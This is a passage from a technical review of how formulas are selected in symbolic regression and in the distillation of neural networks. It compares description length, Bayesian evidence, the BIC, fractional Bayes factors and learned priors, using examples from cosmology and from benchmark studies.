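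An obvious substitute is to treat whatever the formula gets wrong as noise. Reuter and de Franca list this among the standard ways to estimate $\sigma^2$, which is then simply the formula's mean squared error. With that choice, moving from one formula to a more accurate one shortens the errors by

$$\frac N2\ln\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{old}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{new}}}.$$

The gain is proportional to $N$, and in distillation $N$ is the number of queries, which the user chooses.

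The last step on the inverse-square front of Tan and colleagues shows the effect. Going from complexity 18 to 20 adds 0.06 to a mass and lowers the loss from 0.0128 to 0.0125. Tan and colleagues ran their search on 5,000 queries. The arithmetic below is only an illustration, because they did not use description length and the loss may not be a mean squared error. If it is, the gain is

$$2500 \times \ln\frac{0.0128}{0.0125} \approx 59 \text{ nats}.$$

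The longer formula has two more nodes. Both formulas use eight symbols, so the extra nodes add $2\ln 8 = 4.2$ nats to its description. The new constant adds an amount that depends on how many standard errors it is from zero. A gain of 59 nats implies at least 11 standard errors, which would add 1.8 nats, and even 600 would add only 5.8. The total increase is therefore between 6 and 10 nats, far less than the gain of 59, so the longer formula is clearly the better choice by description length.

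With other numbers of queries, and the same two losses, the result can change.

| Queries | Gain in nats | Cost in nats | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 | 5 to 9 | Complexity 18 |
| 5,000 | 59 | 6 to 10 | Complexity 20 |
| 150,000 | 1,779 | 8 to 12 | Complexity 20 |

The crossover is between 400 and 800 queries. The last row gives the size of the full test set from which Tan and colleagues drew their 5,000 examples, so they could have used that many without running another simulation.

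The figure of 59 is rough, because the published losses have only four decimal places and rounding alone could put the gain anywhere between 40 and 79. Tan and colleagues also describe PySR's score in terms of mean absolute error. If the losses are mean absolute errors, the matching noise model is a Laplace distribution, which would double the gain. Neither the rounding nor the change of noise model would make the shorter formula the better choice at 5,000 queries.

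More data should favour a longer formula when each measurement has independent noise, because a pattern that persists through a thousand noisy measurements is probably real. More chronometer measurements would therefore help the Friedmann equation. But the difference between a network and a formula is a fixed function of the input, so two nearby queries have almost the same error. The second query adds little information, yet both count in full in the likelihood.

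Adding 0.06 to the mass does describe the network slightly better, and more queries make this more certain. But a short formula almost never matches a network exactly, so with enough queries, any real improvement, however small, shortens the description of the errors by more than it lengthens the formula. Saving ten nats takes a 0.4% drop in mean squared error at 5,000 queries, but only about 0.013% at 150,000. In the limit, this process selects the network itself, which leaves no errors but, for the component in this example, has more than 180,000 weights.

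PySR's score avoids this problem because it uses the average loss and ignores the number of queries. Bartlett and colleagues criticize the score for this, because more data then need not bring the formula it selects closer to the true one. Their criticism is reasonable for measurements, but ignoring the number of queries is an advantage when the formula describes a network.

### Setting a noise level on purpose

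One remedy is to choose $\sigma$ in advance and treat it as a tolerance. Errors well below $\sigma$ then cost little. With a fixed $\sigma$, the gain from a better formula is

$$\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}\left(\text{MSE}_{\text{old}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{new}}\right),$$

and the Fisher information is also proportional to $N/\sigma^2$. Doubling the number of queries therefore has the same effect as dividing $\sigma$ by $\sqrt2$, and a tolerance means little unless the number of queries is fixed too.

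For example, if we follow the 2023 benchmarks and set $\sigma$ to half the standard deviation of the message, the step from 18 to 20 still gains 34 nats with 5,000 queries. To bring the gain below ten nats, we would have to use fewer than about 1,500 queries or raise $\sigma$ to 92% of the message's standard deviation, which is too large to count as a tolerance for error.

Estimating the noise from the data doesn't help either. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) calculates it from a formula's errors on held-out data, which for a network only measures the formula's misfit again. *MorphingNet* (2026) fits a flat surface to each point's nearest neighbours and treats the remaining scatter as noise, but this overestimates the noise wherever the function curves sharply. For a noiseless network, the estimate would reflect only curvature.

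A better source for $\sigma$ is the spread between several networks trained for the same task, which Makinen and colleagues use to judge whether a formula fits well enough. But 5,000 queries still would not be 5,000 independent tests, because the differences between the networks also vary smoothly with the input.

Another approach measures the improvement per query, so that $N$ no longer appears. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) accepts any model whose divergence from the truth is within a tolerance of the smallest divergence among the available models. To make the tolerance easier to interpret, it expresses each model's improvement over a deliberately uninformative baseline as a share of the possible improvement.

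On Tan and colleagues' front, the natural baseline is the best constant, which has a loss of 0.0888. The most accurate formula improves on it by $\tfrac12\ln(0.0888/0.0125) = 0.980$ nats per query. The formula at complexity 18 achieves 98.8% of that improvement, and the one at complexity 16 achieves 63%. A user who wants the simplest formula that achieves at least 95% would choose the one at complexity 18, whether there were 500 queries or 150,000.

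For data without noise, *MorphingNet* uses a simpler rule that treats a formula as tied with the best if its error is at most 1.1 times as large. If we take the square root of each loss as the error, the formula at 18 has 1.01 times the best error and the formula at 16 has 1.44 times, so only the formula at 18 is tied with the best.

Both rules require the user to choose a number, such as 95% or 1.1. Description length was meant to avoid this choice, and it largely does when the data contain real measurement noise. For a network, the user has to decide which errors matter, and should report the tolerance and the number of queries along with the formula.

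### Operators and notation

Even with a well-chosen noise level, the length of a formula depends on the operator set, as its node count does. The tangent takes $2\ln 2 = 1.4$ nats as a single operator and $5\ln 4 = 6.9$ nats as $\sin x/\cos x$. This difference of 5.5 nats is larger than the margin by which $x^x$ ranked above the Friedmann equation on the supernova data.

Researchers also count the symbols differently. Bartlett and colleagues set $n$ to the number of different symbols in the formula. Mouta and colleagues set $n$ to 10 for every formula, because their search could use ten symbols. This choice can change a ranking. On the supernova data, $\theta_0^{x^{\theta_1}}$ came second with 719.01 nats, just ahead of $\theta_0\theta_1^{-x}$ with 719.05. Both trees have five nodes, but the first uses three different symbols and the second uses four. If each node instead adds $\ln 8$ nats,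 for the eight symbols available in that search, the totals become 723.9 and 722.5 and the order reverses.

The description length of a constant also depends partly on notation, because it changes with the choice of zero. For example, a constant temperature of 20 °C is 293 K, and stating it to the same precision takes 2.7 more nats in kelvins. Changing only the size of the unit, or replacing $\theta x$ with $x/\theta$, makes no difference, because $|\theta|$ and $\sqrt I$ change by reciprocal factors.

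These ambiguities grow when the formula is itself a network. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, train networks whose units compute functions such as squares, sines and products. They repeatedly remove the least important connections and retrain. At each stage, they can multiply out what remains and read it as a formula. To rank these formulas, they use

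$$\frac N2\ln(\text{MSE}) + \lambda N_W,$$

where $N_W$ is the number of remaining connections and $\lambda$ is usually between 0.25 and 1.

The first term is the same one that caused the problem in the SymTorch example, so the balance again depends on the amount of data. One of the datasets has 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals. With $\lambda = 1$, an extra connection must reduce the mean squared error on this dataset by about 2% to be worth including. With 5,000 points, a reduction of 0.04% would be enough.

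The second term depends on how the network happens to express a function. With a single layer of units, a network can compute $x_0x_1$ with one product unit and three connections. It can also use two square units, since

$$x_0x_1 = \tfrac14(x_0+x_1)^2 - \tfrac14(x_0-x_1)^2,$$

which takes six connections. The penalty doubles, although the function is the same. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is "representation dependent" and only a rough stand-in for description length. They therefore report the whole family of formulas and use the score only as a guide.

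## Bayesian evidence and priors over formulas

Description length measures a formula in nats. Bayesian model selection works with probabilities and leads to almost the same calculation, but it keeps two assumptions apart: which values of the constants are plausible, and which forms of formula are plausible. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula $f$ given the data $D$ is

$$P(f|D) = \frac{P(f)\,Z(D|f)}{P(D)}.$$

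Here $P(f)$ is the function prior, the probability we give to the form of the formula before seeing any data. $P(D)$ is the same for every formula, so it does not affect the ranking. $Z(D|f)$ is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

$$Z(D|f) = \int P(D|f,\theta)\,P(\theta|f)\,d\theta.$$

The first factor in the integral is the likelihood for particular values $\theta$ of the constants, and the second is the prior on those values. The evidence is therefore the average likelihood over all possible values of the constants, weighted by the prior, rather than the likelihood at the best values.

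### What a second constant costs

Suppose we have 100 measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, half at $x=-1$ and half at $x=1$. We compare two formulas, a constant $\theta_0$ and a line $\theta_0+\theta_1x$, and give each parameter a uniform prior between −10 and 10.

The best line always fits at least as well as the best constant, because a line can have zero slope. If the best slope is 0.3, the line's log-likelihood is 4.5 nats higher, which makes the data 90 times as probable. But the slope's standard error is 0.1, so most slopes between −10 and 10 fit terribly. Averaging over them multiplies the line's best likelihood by

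$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\times 0.1}{20} = 0.0125.$$

The average over $\theta_0$ has the same effect on both formulas, so it cancels. The evidence for the line is $90\times0.0125=1.13$ times the evidence for the constant, which is close to a tie. With a slope of 0.2, the evidence would favor the constant by about 11 to 1. The averaging itself penalizes the line for its extra constant, so no separate penalty is needed.

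### The Laplace approximation and the BIC

For most formulas, the integral has no closed-form solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with a Gaussian, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies the result further.

1. Let $H(\theta)$ be the likelihood times the prior, with its maximum $\hat H$ at $\hat\theta$. Near the maximum, $\ln H \approx \ln\hat H - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^T I(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where the matrix $I$ measures the curvature.
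2. The volume under a Gaussian bump with $p$ constants is its height times $(2\pi)^{p/2}/\sqrt{\det I}$. This gives the Laplace approximation,

$$\ln Z \approx \ln\hat H + \frac p2\ln 2\pi - \frac12\ln\det I.$$

3. Every measurement adds to the curvature, so with $N$ measurements $\det I$ grows roughly as $N^p$. Keeping only the terms that grow with $N$ leaves $\ln Z \approx \ln\hat{\mathcal L} - \tfrac p2\ln N$, where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the highest likelihood. Multiplying by −2 gives

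$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat{\mathcal L} + p\ln N.$$

*Bayesian symbolic regression* also counts the unknown noise level as a constant, which adds the same amount to every formula's BIC.

In the example, the BIC penalises the slope by $\tfrac12\ln 100 = 2.3$ nats, while the full calculation penalises it by 4.4. The difference comes from the terms dropped in step 3, one of which contains the prior. The full calculation would also give 2.3 nats if the slope's prior covered a range 2.5 wide instead of 20. The BIC therefore makes an implicit assumption about the constants.

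The Laplace approximation can also fail when the likelihood has several peaks. This may happen for $\sin(\theta x)$, because very different frequencies can fit the same few points. Bomarito and Leser (2025) use the approximation in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* because it is orders of magnitude faster than estimating the integral by sampling, though they note that it is less accurate for many common formulas.

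### Vague priors and the fractional Bayes factor

If we know less about the constants and let them lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, the fitted slope is still 0.3, but the averaging factor is a hundred times smaller, and the evidence favors the constant formula by 89 to 1. With an infinite range, the evidence would favor the constant formula whatever the line's slope.

Choosing prior ranges for constants is a serious problem in symbolic regression, because a search may compare millions of formulas and nobody knows a sensible range for the constants in each one. Bartlett and colleagues point out that using the same wide range for every constant doesn't help, since widening it lowers the evidence more for formulas with more constants.

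One remedy is to use part of the data to narrow the prior and the rest to compare the formulas, but the result then depends on how we split the data. The fractional Bayes factor, which the statistician Anthony O'Hagan introduced in 1995, avoids the split by raising the likelihood to a power $b$ between 0 and 1. Each formula gets the score

$$q_b(f) = \frac{\int P(D|f,\theta)\,P(\theta|f)\,d\theta}{\int P(D|f,\theta)^b\,P(\theta|f)\,d\theta},$$

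and the fractional Bayes factor is the ratio of two formulas' scores. If the prior is uniform over a range of width $W$, the factor $1/W$ appears in both integrals and cancels, however large $W$ is.

With a uniform prior, the Laplace approximation makes the score easy to compute. The bump in the lower integral has height $\hat{\mathcal L}^b$, and its curvature is $b$ times that of the upper one. Everything else cancels, leaving

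$$\ln q_b \approx (1-b)\ln\hat{\mathcal L} + \frac p2\ln b.$$

Bartlett and colleagues use $b = 1/\sqrt N$, which makes the penalty per constant half that of the BIC. The table applies the different rules to the line and the constant.

| Rule | Odds for the line at a slope of 0.3 | Slope at which the formulas tie |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, constants within ±10 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Evidence, constants within ±1,000 | 1 to 89 | 0.42 |
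| BIC | 9 to 1 | 0.21 |
| Fractional Bayes factor, $b = 0.1$ | 18 to 1 | 0.16 |

The user still has to choose $b$. Another of O'Hagan's suggestions, $b = (\ln N)/N$, would move the tie from a slope of 0.16 to 0.18. But the user makes one choice of $b$ for all formulas, which is easier to state and defend than a separate range for every constant. A drawback is that the curvature cancels too, so the score, unlike description length, does not penalise constants that need fine tuning. All of these rules also need a noise level, which a teacher network does not supply.

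### Description length as a function prior

The evidence accounts for a formula's constants but not for its form. Neither $\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)$ nor $\sin(\sin(x_1+x_2))$ has any constants, so the evidence for each is just its likelihood.

Giving every formula the same prior probability would favor long formulas as a group, because there are far more of them than short ones. If each extra node multiplied the number of formulas by five, formulas of the maximum length would together have 80% of the prior probability.

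Description length avoids this with a particular function prior. Desmond compares its formula with the Laplace approximation and finds that the two are effectively equivalent if

$$-\ln P(f) = k\ln n + \sum_j\ln c_j,$$

where, as before, $k$ is the number of nodes, $n$ the number of different symbols and $c_j$ the whole numbers left by simplification. Without such whole numbers, the prior probability is proportional to $n^{-k}$. Bartlett and colleagues' version of the comparison has another 0.87 nats per constant, which multiplies the prior by 0.42 for each one. The $\ln|\theta|$ in the description length acts as a prior on the constant itself, with a density proportional to $1/|\theta|$.

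For the cosmic chronometers, almost all of the preference for $\theta_0x^2$ over the Friedmann equation came from the prior, which depends on how the formulas are written. The formula $\theta_0x^2$ has five nodes and three symbols, so its prior is proportional to $3^{-5}$, or 1/243. The Friedmann equation has seven nodes when written with a power operator, but its description length uses the version with $x^3$ multiplied out. That version has nine nodes and four symbols, so its prior is proportional to $4^{-9}$, or 1/262,144. The prior therefore made $\theta_0x^2$ about 1,080 times as probable before the data were considered. Desmond gives the final ratio as 1,240, which is close to the prior ratio because the benefit of the Friedmann equation's better fit nearly cancelled the penalty for its extra constant.

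### The Bayesian machine scientist

A function prior can instead come from formulas that scientists already use. Guimerà and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, built a search program on this idea. Its prior, as *Bayesian symbolic regression* gives it, is

$$P(f) \propto \exp\Big[-\sum_o\big(\alpha_o n_o + \beta_o n_o^2\big)\Big],$$

where $n_o$ is the number of times operator $o$ appears in the formula. The program adjusts $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_o$ until random formulas from the prior contain each operator about as often, and with about as much variation, as formulas collected from Wikipedia. An operator that is rare there has a high cost. The total score is half the BIC minus $\ln P(f)$, and lower is better.

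The machine scientist explores formulas by a random walk. According to Reuter and de Franca, it replaces a small branch of the formula's tree in 50% of steps, adds or removes an operator at the top in 45%, and swaps a single node in 5%. It then applies the Metropolis rule, which always accepts a better formula and accepts one that is worse by $\Delta$ nats with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, apart from a correction for moves that are proposed more often in one direction than the other. In the long run, it visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data.

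*Bayesian symbolic regression* compares the machine scientist with PySR run on default settings. When the data were a constant plus noise, the machine scientist found the constant in all twelve combinations of sample size and noise level, and PySR never did. PySR's score measures improvement over a simpler formula, and no formula is simpler than a constant. On data from a straight line, both programs did well at low noise, but PySR badly overfitted at high noise.

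#### When the true formula is out of reach

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, used the same approach to ask when a true formula can be learned from noisy data. They found that it can be learned at low noise, but that above some noise level no method can learn it. *Bayesian symbolic regression* explains this transition by comparing the true formula with the trivial formula that has the highest prior.

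Suppose the trivial formula is a constant and starts 10 nats ahead. If the true formula's outputs have standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the true formula typically gains

$$\frac N2\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats from its better fit. With 100 measurements, this exceeds 10 as long as the noise is below about $2.1s$. With 1,000 measurements and the same head start, the limit rises to about $7s$.

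The claim that no method can do better holds only on average, when true formulas occur as often as the prior assumes. Nobody knows how often each kind of formula occurs in nature, so another prior could do better on a particular problem. A teacher network usually has no short formula that describes it exactly. In that case, the guarantee that enough data will identify the true formula does not apply.

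As with description length, the prior on a formula's form matters less as the number of queries grows. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues estimate the noise from each formula's own errors. With this method and thousands of queries, a prior difference of a few nats can decide only between formulas with almost identical errors.

### The Katz back-off model

Like a node count, the machine scientist's prior ignores how the operators are arranged, so it cannot favour $\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)$ over $\sin(\sin(x_1+x_2))$, although a physicist would. Bartlett and colleagues address this with a Katz back-off model, a simple language model that predicts each word from the few words before it. Applied to a formula, it predicts each node from the few nodes above it in the tree.

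1. The model divides every formula in a training collection into short phrases, each consisting of a node and its nearest ancestors. For the second input of an operator such as addition, the phrase also includes the first input.
2. It counts how often each phrase occurs. If a sine occurs 40 times in the collection and contains a plain variable 20 times, the raw probability of a variable inside a sine is 0.5.
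3. It lowers these probabilities slightly, to reserve some for phrases that never occurred.
4. For a phrase that never occurred, it "backs off" by dropping the most distant ancestor and looking up the shorter phrase. It multiplies the result by a weight that makes all the probabilities add up to one.
5. It multiplies the probabilities of all the nodes to get the prior probability of the formula.

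Reuter and de Franca use the example $\sin(x)+\sin(x-y)$, whose probability is a product of seven factors, one for each node. With phrases of up to three nodes, the first factor is the probability of a plus sign at the top of a tree, the second is the probability of a sine under a plus sign, and the third is the probability of another sine beside the first. The factor for the minus sign depends on the sine and the plus sign above it.

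Suppose the training collection has no sine directly inside another, and step 3 reserves 5% of the probability for symbols never seen in that position. If sines make up a fifth of all occurrences of those symbols elsewhere, a sine inside a sine gets a probability of 1%, so the nested formula is unlikely but still possible.

Bartlett and colleagues trained the model on 161 scientific equations, mostly from Feynman's physics lectures. A node's parent gave a lot of information about the node, and its grandparent added little, so they used only the parent. They then ranked formulas for the expansion of the universe again, using the learned prior in place of $k\ln n$. On the supernova data, $x^x$ dropped out of the top four, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth place, although it was not among the 161 equations.

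The model also learns habits of notation. It assigned a log-probability 0.41 nats higher to $x(2x+1/x)$ divided by a constant than to the same expression multiplied by a constant, although the two forms describe the same functions. Because it scores only a few nodes at a time, it can give a high probability to a strange formula whose parts are all common.

### Two priors for the early universe

The effect of a learned prior is clearest in a study of inflation, a brief period of accelerated expansion that most cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. In the simplest theories, a single field $\phi$ drives inflation, and a formula for the field's potential energy, $V(\phi)$, defines the theory. Physicists have proposed many such formulas over forty years, but observations provide effectively three numbers to test them: the overall strength of the early density variations; the spectral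 index, $0.9649\pm0.0042$, which describes how that strength depends on scale; and an upper limit of 0.028 on $r$, the relative strength of gravitational waves.

Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, generated every formula up to eight or nine nodes and ranked them by description length. They used two operator sets. Set A had sine, square root, square and cube, while set B had a general power operator instead. With the size-based prior, the winner for both sets was

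$$V = \exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi))).$$

No physicist had proposed a formula like this one. It has no constants, and it counts as simple under the prior because it repeats one operator. Its six nodes use only three different symbols, so encoding its form takes $6\ln 3 = 6.59$ nats.

Sousa and colleagues then replaced this prior with a Katz model trained on published inflation potentials, 45 for set A and 58 for set B. The winners became

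$$V = \theta_0\big(\theta_1 + \log(\phi)^2\big)\ \text{for set A},\qquad V = \theta_0\,\phi^{\theta_1/\phi}\ \text{for set B}.$$

The table shows the changes for set A, in nats. The lengths for errors can be negative because they come from probability densities, which can exceed 1. Only the differences between lengths matter.

| | Nested exponential | $\theta_0(\theta_1+\log(\phi)^2)$ | $\theta_0\phi^2$ |
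|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −12.65 | −12.90 | 31.82 |
| Constants | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Form, size-based prior | 6.59 | 12.54 | 5.55 |
| Form, learned prior | at least 14.0 | 9.28 | 5.49 |
| Total, size-based prior | −6.06 | 1.03 | 38.06 |
| Total, learned prior | at least 1.3 | −2.23 | 38.01 |

The size-based figures for the logarithmic formula come from its seven nodes and six symbols. The nested exponential is not among the ten best formulas under the learned prior, so its lower limits come from the tenth, which totals 1.34. Changing the prior therefore made the nested exponential at least 1,600 times less probable, while the two winners differ in fit by only a quarter of a nat.

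The data rule out some formulas under either prior. The quadratic potential $\theta_0\phi^2$ is short and familiar, but it predicts $r = 0.132$, far above the limit. Among formulas that fit, the ranking depends almost entirely on the prior. Starobinsky inflation, the best-known surviving theory, fits as well as the nested exponential, but its longer form put it 1,272nd for set B under the size-based prior.

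#### Knowledge, or the prior coming back

The learned prior probably added useful knowledge. Forty years of theoretical work can show that theories of particles rarely produce towers of exponentials, which three measurements can't show. The prior also did more than return a formula from its training collection. Sousa and colleagues note that the logarithmic potential isn't in the collection, although it closely resembles potentials from early supersymmetric theories. For set B, the winning formula is nested and unlike the published ones.

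However, published potentials reflect what theorists found interesting or easy to calculate, as well as what is physically plausible. Some theories may also have attracted attention because they fitted earlier measurements of the same quantities, and the analysis would then partly count those measurements twice. Reuter and de Franca warn that such a prior can keep a search from exploring reasonable new formulas. The prior also does not guarantee sound physics. With its best-fitting constants, the logarithmic potential falls without limit as $\phi$ grows, so the theory would need further terms to be stable.

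The result for set A is best read as a good candidate if the true potential resembles published ones. It isn't independent support for the published theories, because their style was an input. Better data could eventually reduce the prior's influence, but perhaps not soon. The set A winners predict $r = 0.002$ and $r = 0.00008$, so both would satisfy the upper limit of about 0.003 that Sousa and colleagues expect from the Simons Observatory, a set of telescopes in Chile.

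In symbolic distillation, the choice of equations used to train the prior depends on what the formula is meant to describe. Textbook equations may be a good guide to a physical law, but there is no particular reason to expect a network of ReLU units to compute functions that look like them. A prior trained on physics equations could favor the familiar law over the slightly wrong function that the network actually computes.

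### Reporting a weighted set of formulas

If every formula has a posterior probability, we can report several formulas with weights. For the ten best inflation potentials with set A and the size-based prior, each weight is proportional to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total description length. The nested exponential gets 43% of the weight among those ten, and less when the other formulas are included. Even if we accept the prior completely, it is probably not the right formula, and reporting it alone would hide this.

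Bomarito and Leser produce such a set with sequential Monte Carlo. The method starts with 2,000 random formulas and introduces the data gradually, by raising each formula's fractional Bayes score to a power that increases from 0 to 1. At each stage, the program copies high-scoring formulas, drops low-scoring ones, and mutates the copies to keep them varied. A formula's share of the final population estimates its posterior probability.

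They tested the method on 12 difficult equations from Feynman's lectures, with 500 noisy data points each and 20 runs per equation. Choosing the most common formula in the final population gave better predictions and identified the true equation more often than choosing the one with the best score on the training data. It also did better than choosing by error on a separate validation set, even though that uses additional data.

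The counts are only approximate probabilities. Bomarito and Leser intended all formulas to have equal prior probability, but their random generator produces some more often than others. The acceptance rule also does not correct for mutations that are more likely in one direction than in the other, so formulas that are easy to reach may be counted too often. The program can also count two versions of the same function separately, such as $\theta_0(1+\theta_1)$ and $\theta_0+\theta_1$, which splits the function's weight between them.

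Bomarito and Leser suggest collecting more data where the outputs of the formulas in a set spread apart. In a small demonstration, they fitted 25 noisy points from a bell curve and plotted the outputs of all 2,000 resulting formulas together.

Few researchers report uncertainty of this kind. Reuter and de Franca found only 18 relevant works for their survey: 11 Bayesian, 4 that measure uncertainty in other ways, and 3 on model selection. They distinguish uncertainty about a formula's constants from uncertainty about which formula is best. A confidence interval for a constant is calculated as if the formula's form were right, so a narrow interval can look reassuring even when another form fits just as well.

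A set of formulas can be useful without probabilities. Jacobson and colleagues keep every formula their network passes through as it is pruned. They applied this method to the energy of 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals. The formula they selected combined sines with powers of the angle between the crystals and had an $R^2$ of 0.79 on test data. Separate PySR runs gave formulas with different combinations of square roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, and $R^2$ values from about 0.60 to 0.93. These formulas are not all equally good, but their variety shows how little 96 points constrain the form.

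Jacobson and colleagues test which parts of a formula matter by removing one term at a time and measuring how wide the error band must then be to contain 90% of new data. On a benchmark with the known equation $\beta(1+\alpha\cos\theta)$, removing either of the two true terms raised the band's half-width from 0.018 to 4.7 or more, while removing small spurious terms reduced it. This test checks the terms of one formula. The family of formulas comes from a single network, so it may not include the very different formulas that another search would find.

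### Near-certainty without evidence

Weighted sets can also give a false sense of certainty, as Desmond shows with an example from galaxy dynamics. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies accelerate more than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. In a rival theory, modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), the laws of motion or gravity change at very low accelerations. As the acceleration expected from visible matter approaches zero, the observed acceleration becomes proportional to the square root of the expected acceleration.

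Desmond and colleagues fitted every short formula relating the two accelerations, then added up the posterior probabilities of the formulas with each kind of limit. Formulas in which the observed acceleration levels off at a constant had a total probability of almost 1. Taken at face value, this result would rule out MOND's square-root limit.

They then repeated the analysis on artificial data generated from a MOND formula, which has the square-root limit by construction. The total probability for the constant limit was again almost 1. The result from the real data is therefore not evidence against MOND on this point, since the analysis would have given the same result if MOND were true. The measurements cover a limited range and have large uncertainties, so they constrain the behavior near zero only weakly. Most short formulas that fit well over the measured range happen to level off below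 that range.

Averaging over many formulas did not help, because nearly all of them shared the same unsupported feature. The artificial data exposed the problem, and the same test works for a teacher network. Before reporting that a network's function levels off or grows without limit, a researcher can take a formula with a different limit that fits the network about as well, evaluate it at the same query inputs, and repeat the whole analysis on its outputs. If the posterior still assigns the same high probability to the original limit, that probability does not come from the network.

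## Experiments on how the rule and the search change the result

Researchers can test a selection rule directly by hiding the known correct formula among wrong ones and checking where the rule ranks it. Soltani and colleagues did this in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*. They computed seven known functions, such as $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$, at 100 random points each and added noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the outputs.

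They made wrong formulas by replacing a random node of the true formula's tree with a random subtree and refitting the constants. They kept a formula only if it fitted the noisy data better than the true formula did, and continued until they had 100 for each function.

The table shows where each of six rules ranked the true formula. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works like the BIC but adds a penalty of 2 for each constant instead of $\ln N$, which is 4.6 with 100 points. A corrected version of the AIC penalises constants slightly more when data are scarce. The bootstrap rule refits each formula to 200 artificially noisy datasets and penalises it if its predictions follow the noise.

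| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.14 |
| BIC | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Corrected AIC | 11 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7.42 |
| AIC | 13 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 8.85 |
| Bootstrap | 13 | 48 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 27 | 74 | 31.71 |
| Training error | 77 | 86 | 91 | 77 | 26 | 21 | 54 | 61.71 |

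No rule ranked the true formula first for any of the seven functions. The top-ranked formulas could still be good approximations, and those ranked first by description length had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points for six of the functions.

Ranking by training error did worse than chance, since a random order would put the true formula at about 51 on average. If all 100 rivals fit better, the true formula should always come last. It doesn't, probably because the researchers also refitted its constants before ranking it, which would improve its fit.

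The gap between description length and the BIC is too small to show which is better. Description length has the better mean, but the BIC ranked the true formula higher on four of the seven functions and has the better median (5 against 6). The bootstrap rule was at a disadvantage because it had to estimate the noise level, whereas the two Akaike criteria, the BIC and description length used the true value.

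Soltani and colleagues also built the list in a way that favours rules that penalise complexity heavily. Every rival formula fits the data better than the true one, so the list contains no formulas that are too simple to fit well. A rule that selects such formulas would fail badly in practice, but this test can't detect that.

### Real data and evolved formulas

According to Soltani and colleagues, *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression using Genetic Programming* (Ramlan and colleagues, 2026) compared training error, the AIC, the BIC, description length and PySR's score on 20 real datasets, using formulas from actual evolutionary searches. No rule was reliable on all the datasets. Rules that mainly reward accuracy often led to overfitting, and rules that mainly reward simplicity led to underfitting.

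Soltani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference but leave the question open. The real data may not have the simple Gaussian noise that the rules assume. The source of the candidates may also matter. A real search returns formulas that are too simple as well as ones that are too long, so a heavy penalty can lead to the choice of one that is too simple. This would explain why Ramlan and colleagues saw underfitting and Soltani and colleagues did not.

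There is separate evidence that the source of the candidates matters. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shortens formulas after a search has finished. It finds constants that could be zero, infinite or equal to another constant without contradicting the data, makes the change, and refits what is left. The standard version accepts or rejects the shorter formula by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest. For comparison, the researchers ran a version that uses the BIC instead, with everything else unchanged.

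On ten problems that the researchers designed by hand, cross-validation and the BIC did equally well. When the starting formula contained the true one, each rule recovered it in 47% of runs on average. The researchers then took about 350 formulas from the Pareto fronts of an evolutionary search. For 142 of these, cross-validation gave a result that was shorter or more accurate than the BIC's and no worse on the other measure. The reverse was true for 51, and the rest were ties or trade-offs.

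In one of the hand-designed problems, choosing by BIC would have kept a term that made predictions worse. The starting formula contained a fraction whose denominator came close to zero within the range of the data. Near such a point the fraction has a tall, narrow spike, which the fit can use to match an individual measurement. Removing the fraction raised the BIC by about 80, which with 100 measurements means that the squared error on the data more than doubled. But the cross-validated error fell from about 2.5 to 0.02, because the spike had moved each time the formula was refitted and ruined the predictions for the points left out.

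These experiments raise the theoretical question of whether a search would find the right function if it had unlimited data. Soltani and colleagues cite Senn's *Model Recovery in Symbolic Regression* (2025) as a recent return to the theory of when evolutionary search is consistent, meaning that its predictions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate. A consistent search could still return the wrong formula, because a long enough polynomial can approximate a sine to any desired accuracy.

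### Formulas that the search never finds

A selection rule can only choose from the formulas the search returns. Bartlett and colleagues tested how much searches miss, using 100,000 noise-free points from a standard benchmark based on the normal curve. Their exhaustive search found the curve's formula at complexity 7. PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice were given the same data, and none of them found it. DataModeler eventually matched its accuracy, but with a much longer formula of a different form.

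Desmond later reported the same benchmark with a fifth program, Operon. Operon did find the normal curve, but with unnecessary constants that raised the complexity to 11. The other programs matched the exhaustive search up to complexity 5 and improved only slightly after that.

More computing time would probably not have helped PySR or DataModeler much. Each ran for 10 hours on 24 processor cores, and its results did not change after the first 5 hours. The exhaustive search used less computation, about 150 core-hours compared with 240 for each of the other two. Someone using only PySR would have seen the front stop improving and had no sign that an exact seven-node formula existed. Because the data had no noise, this case closely resembles distillation.

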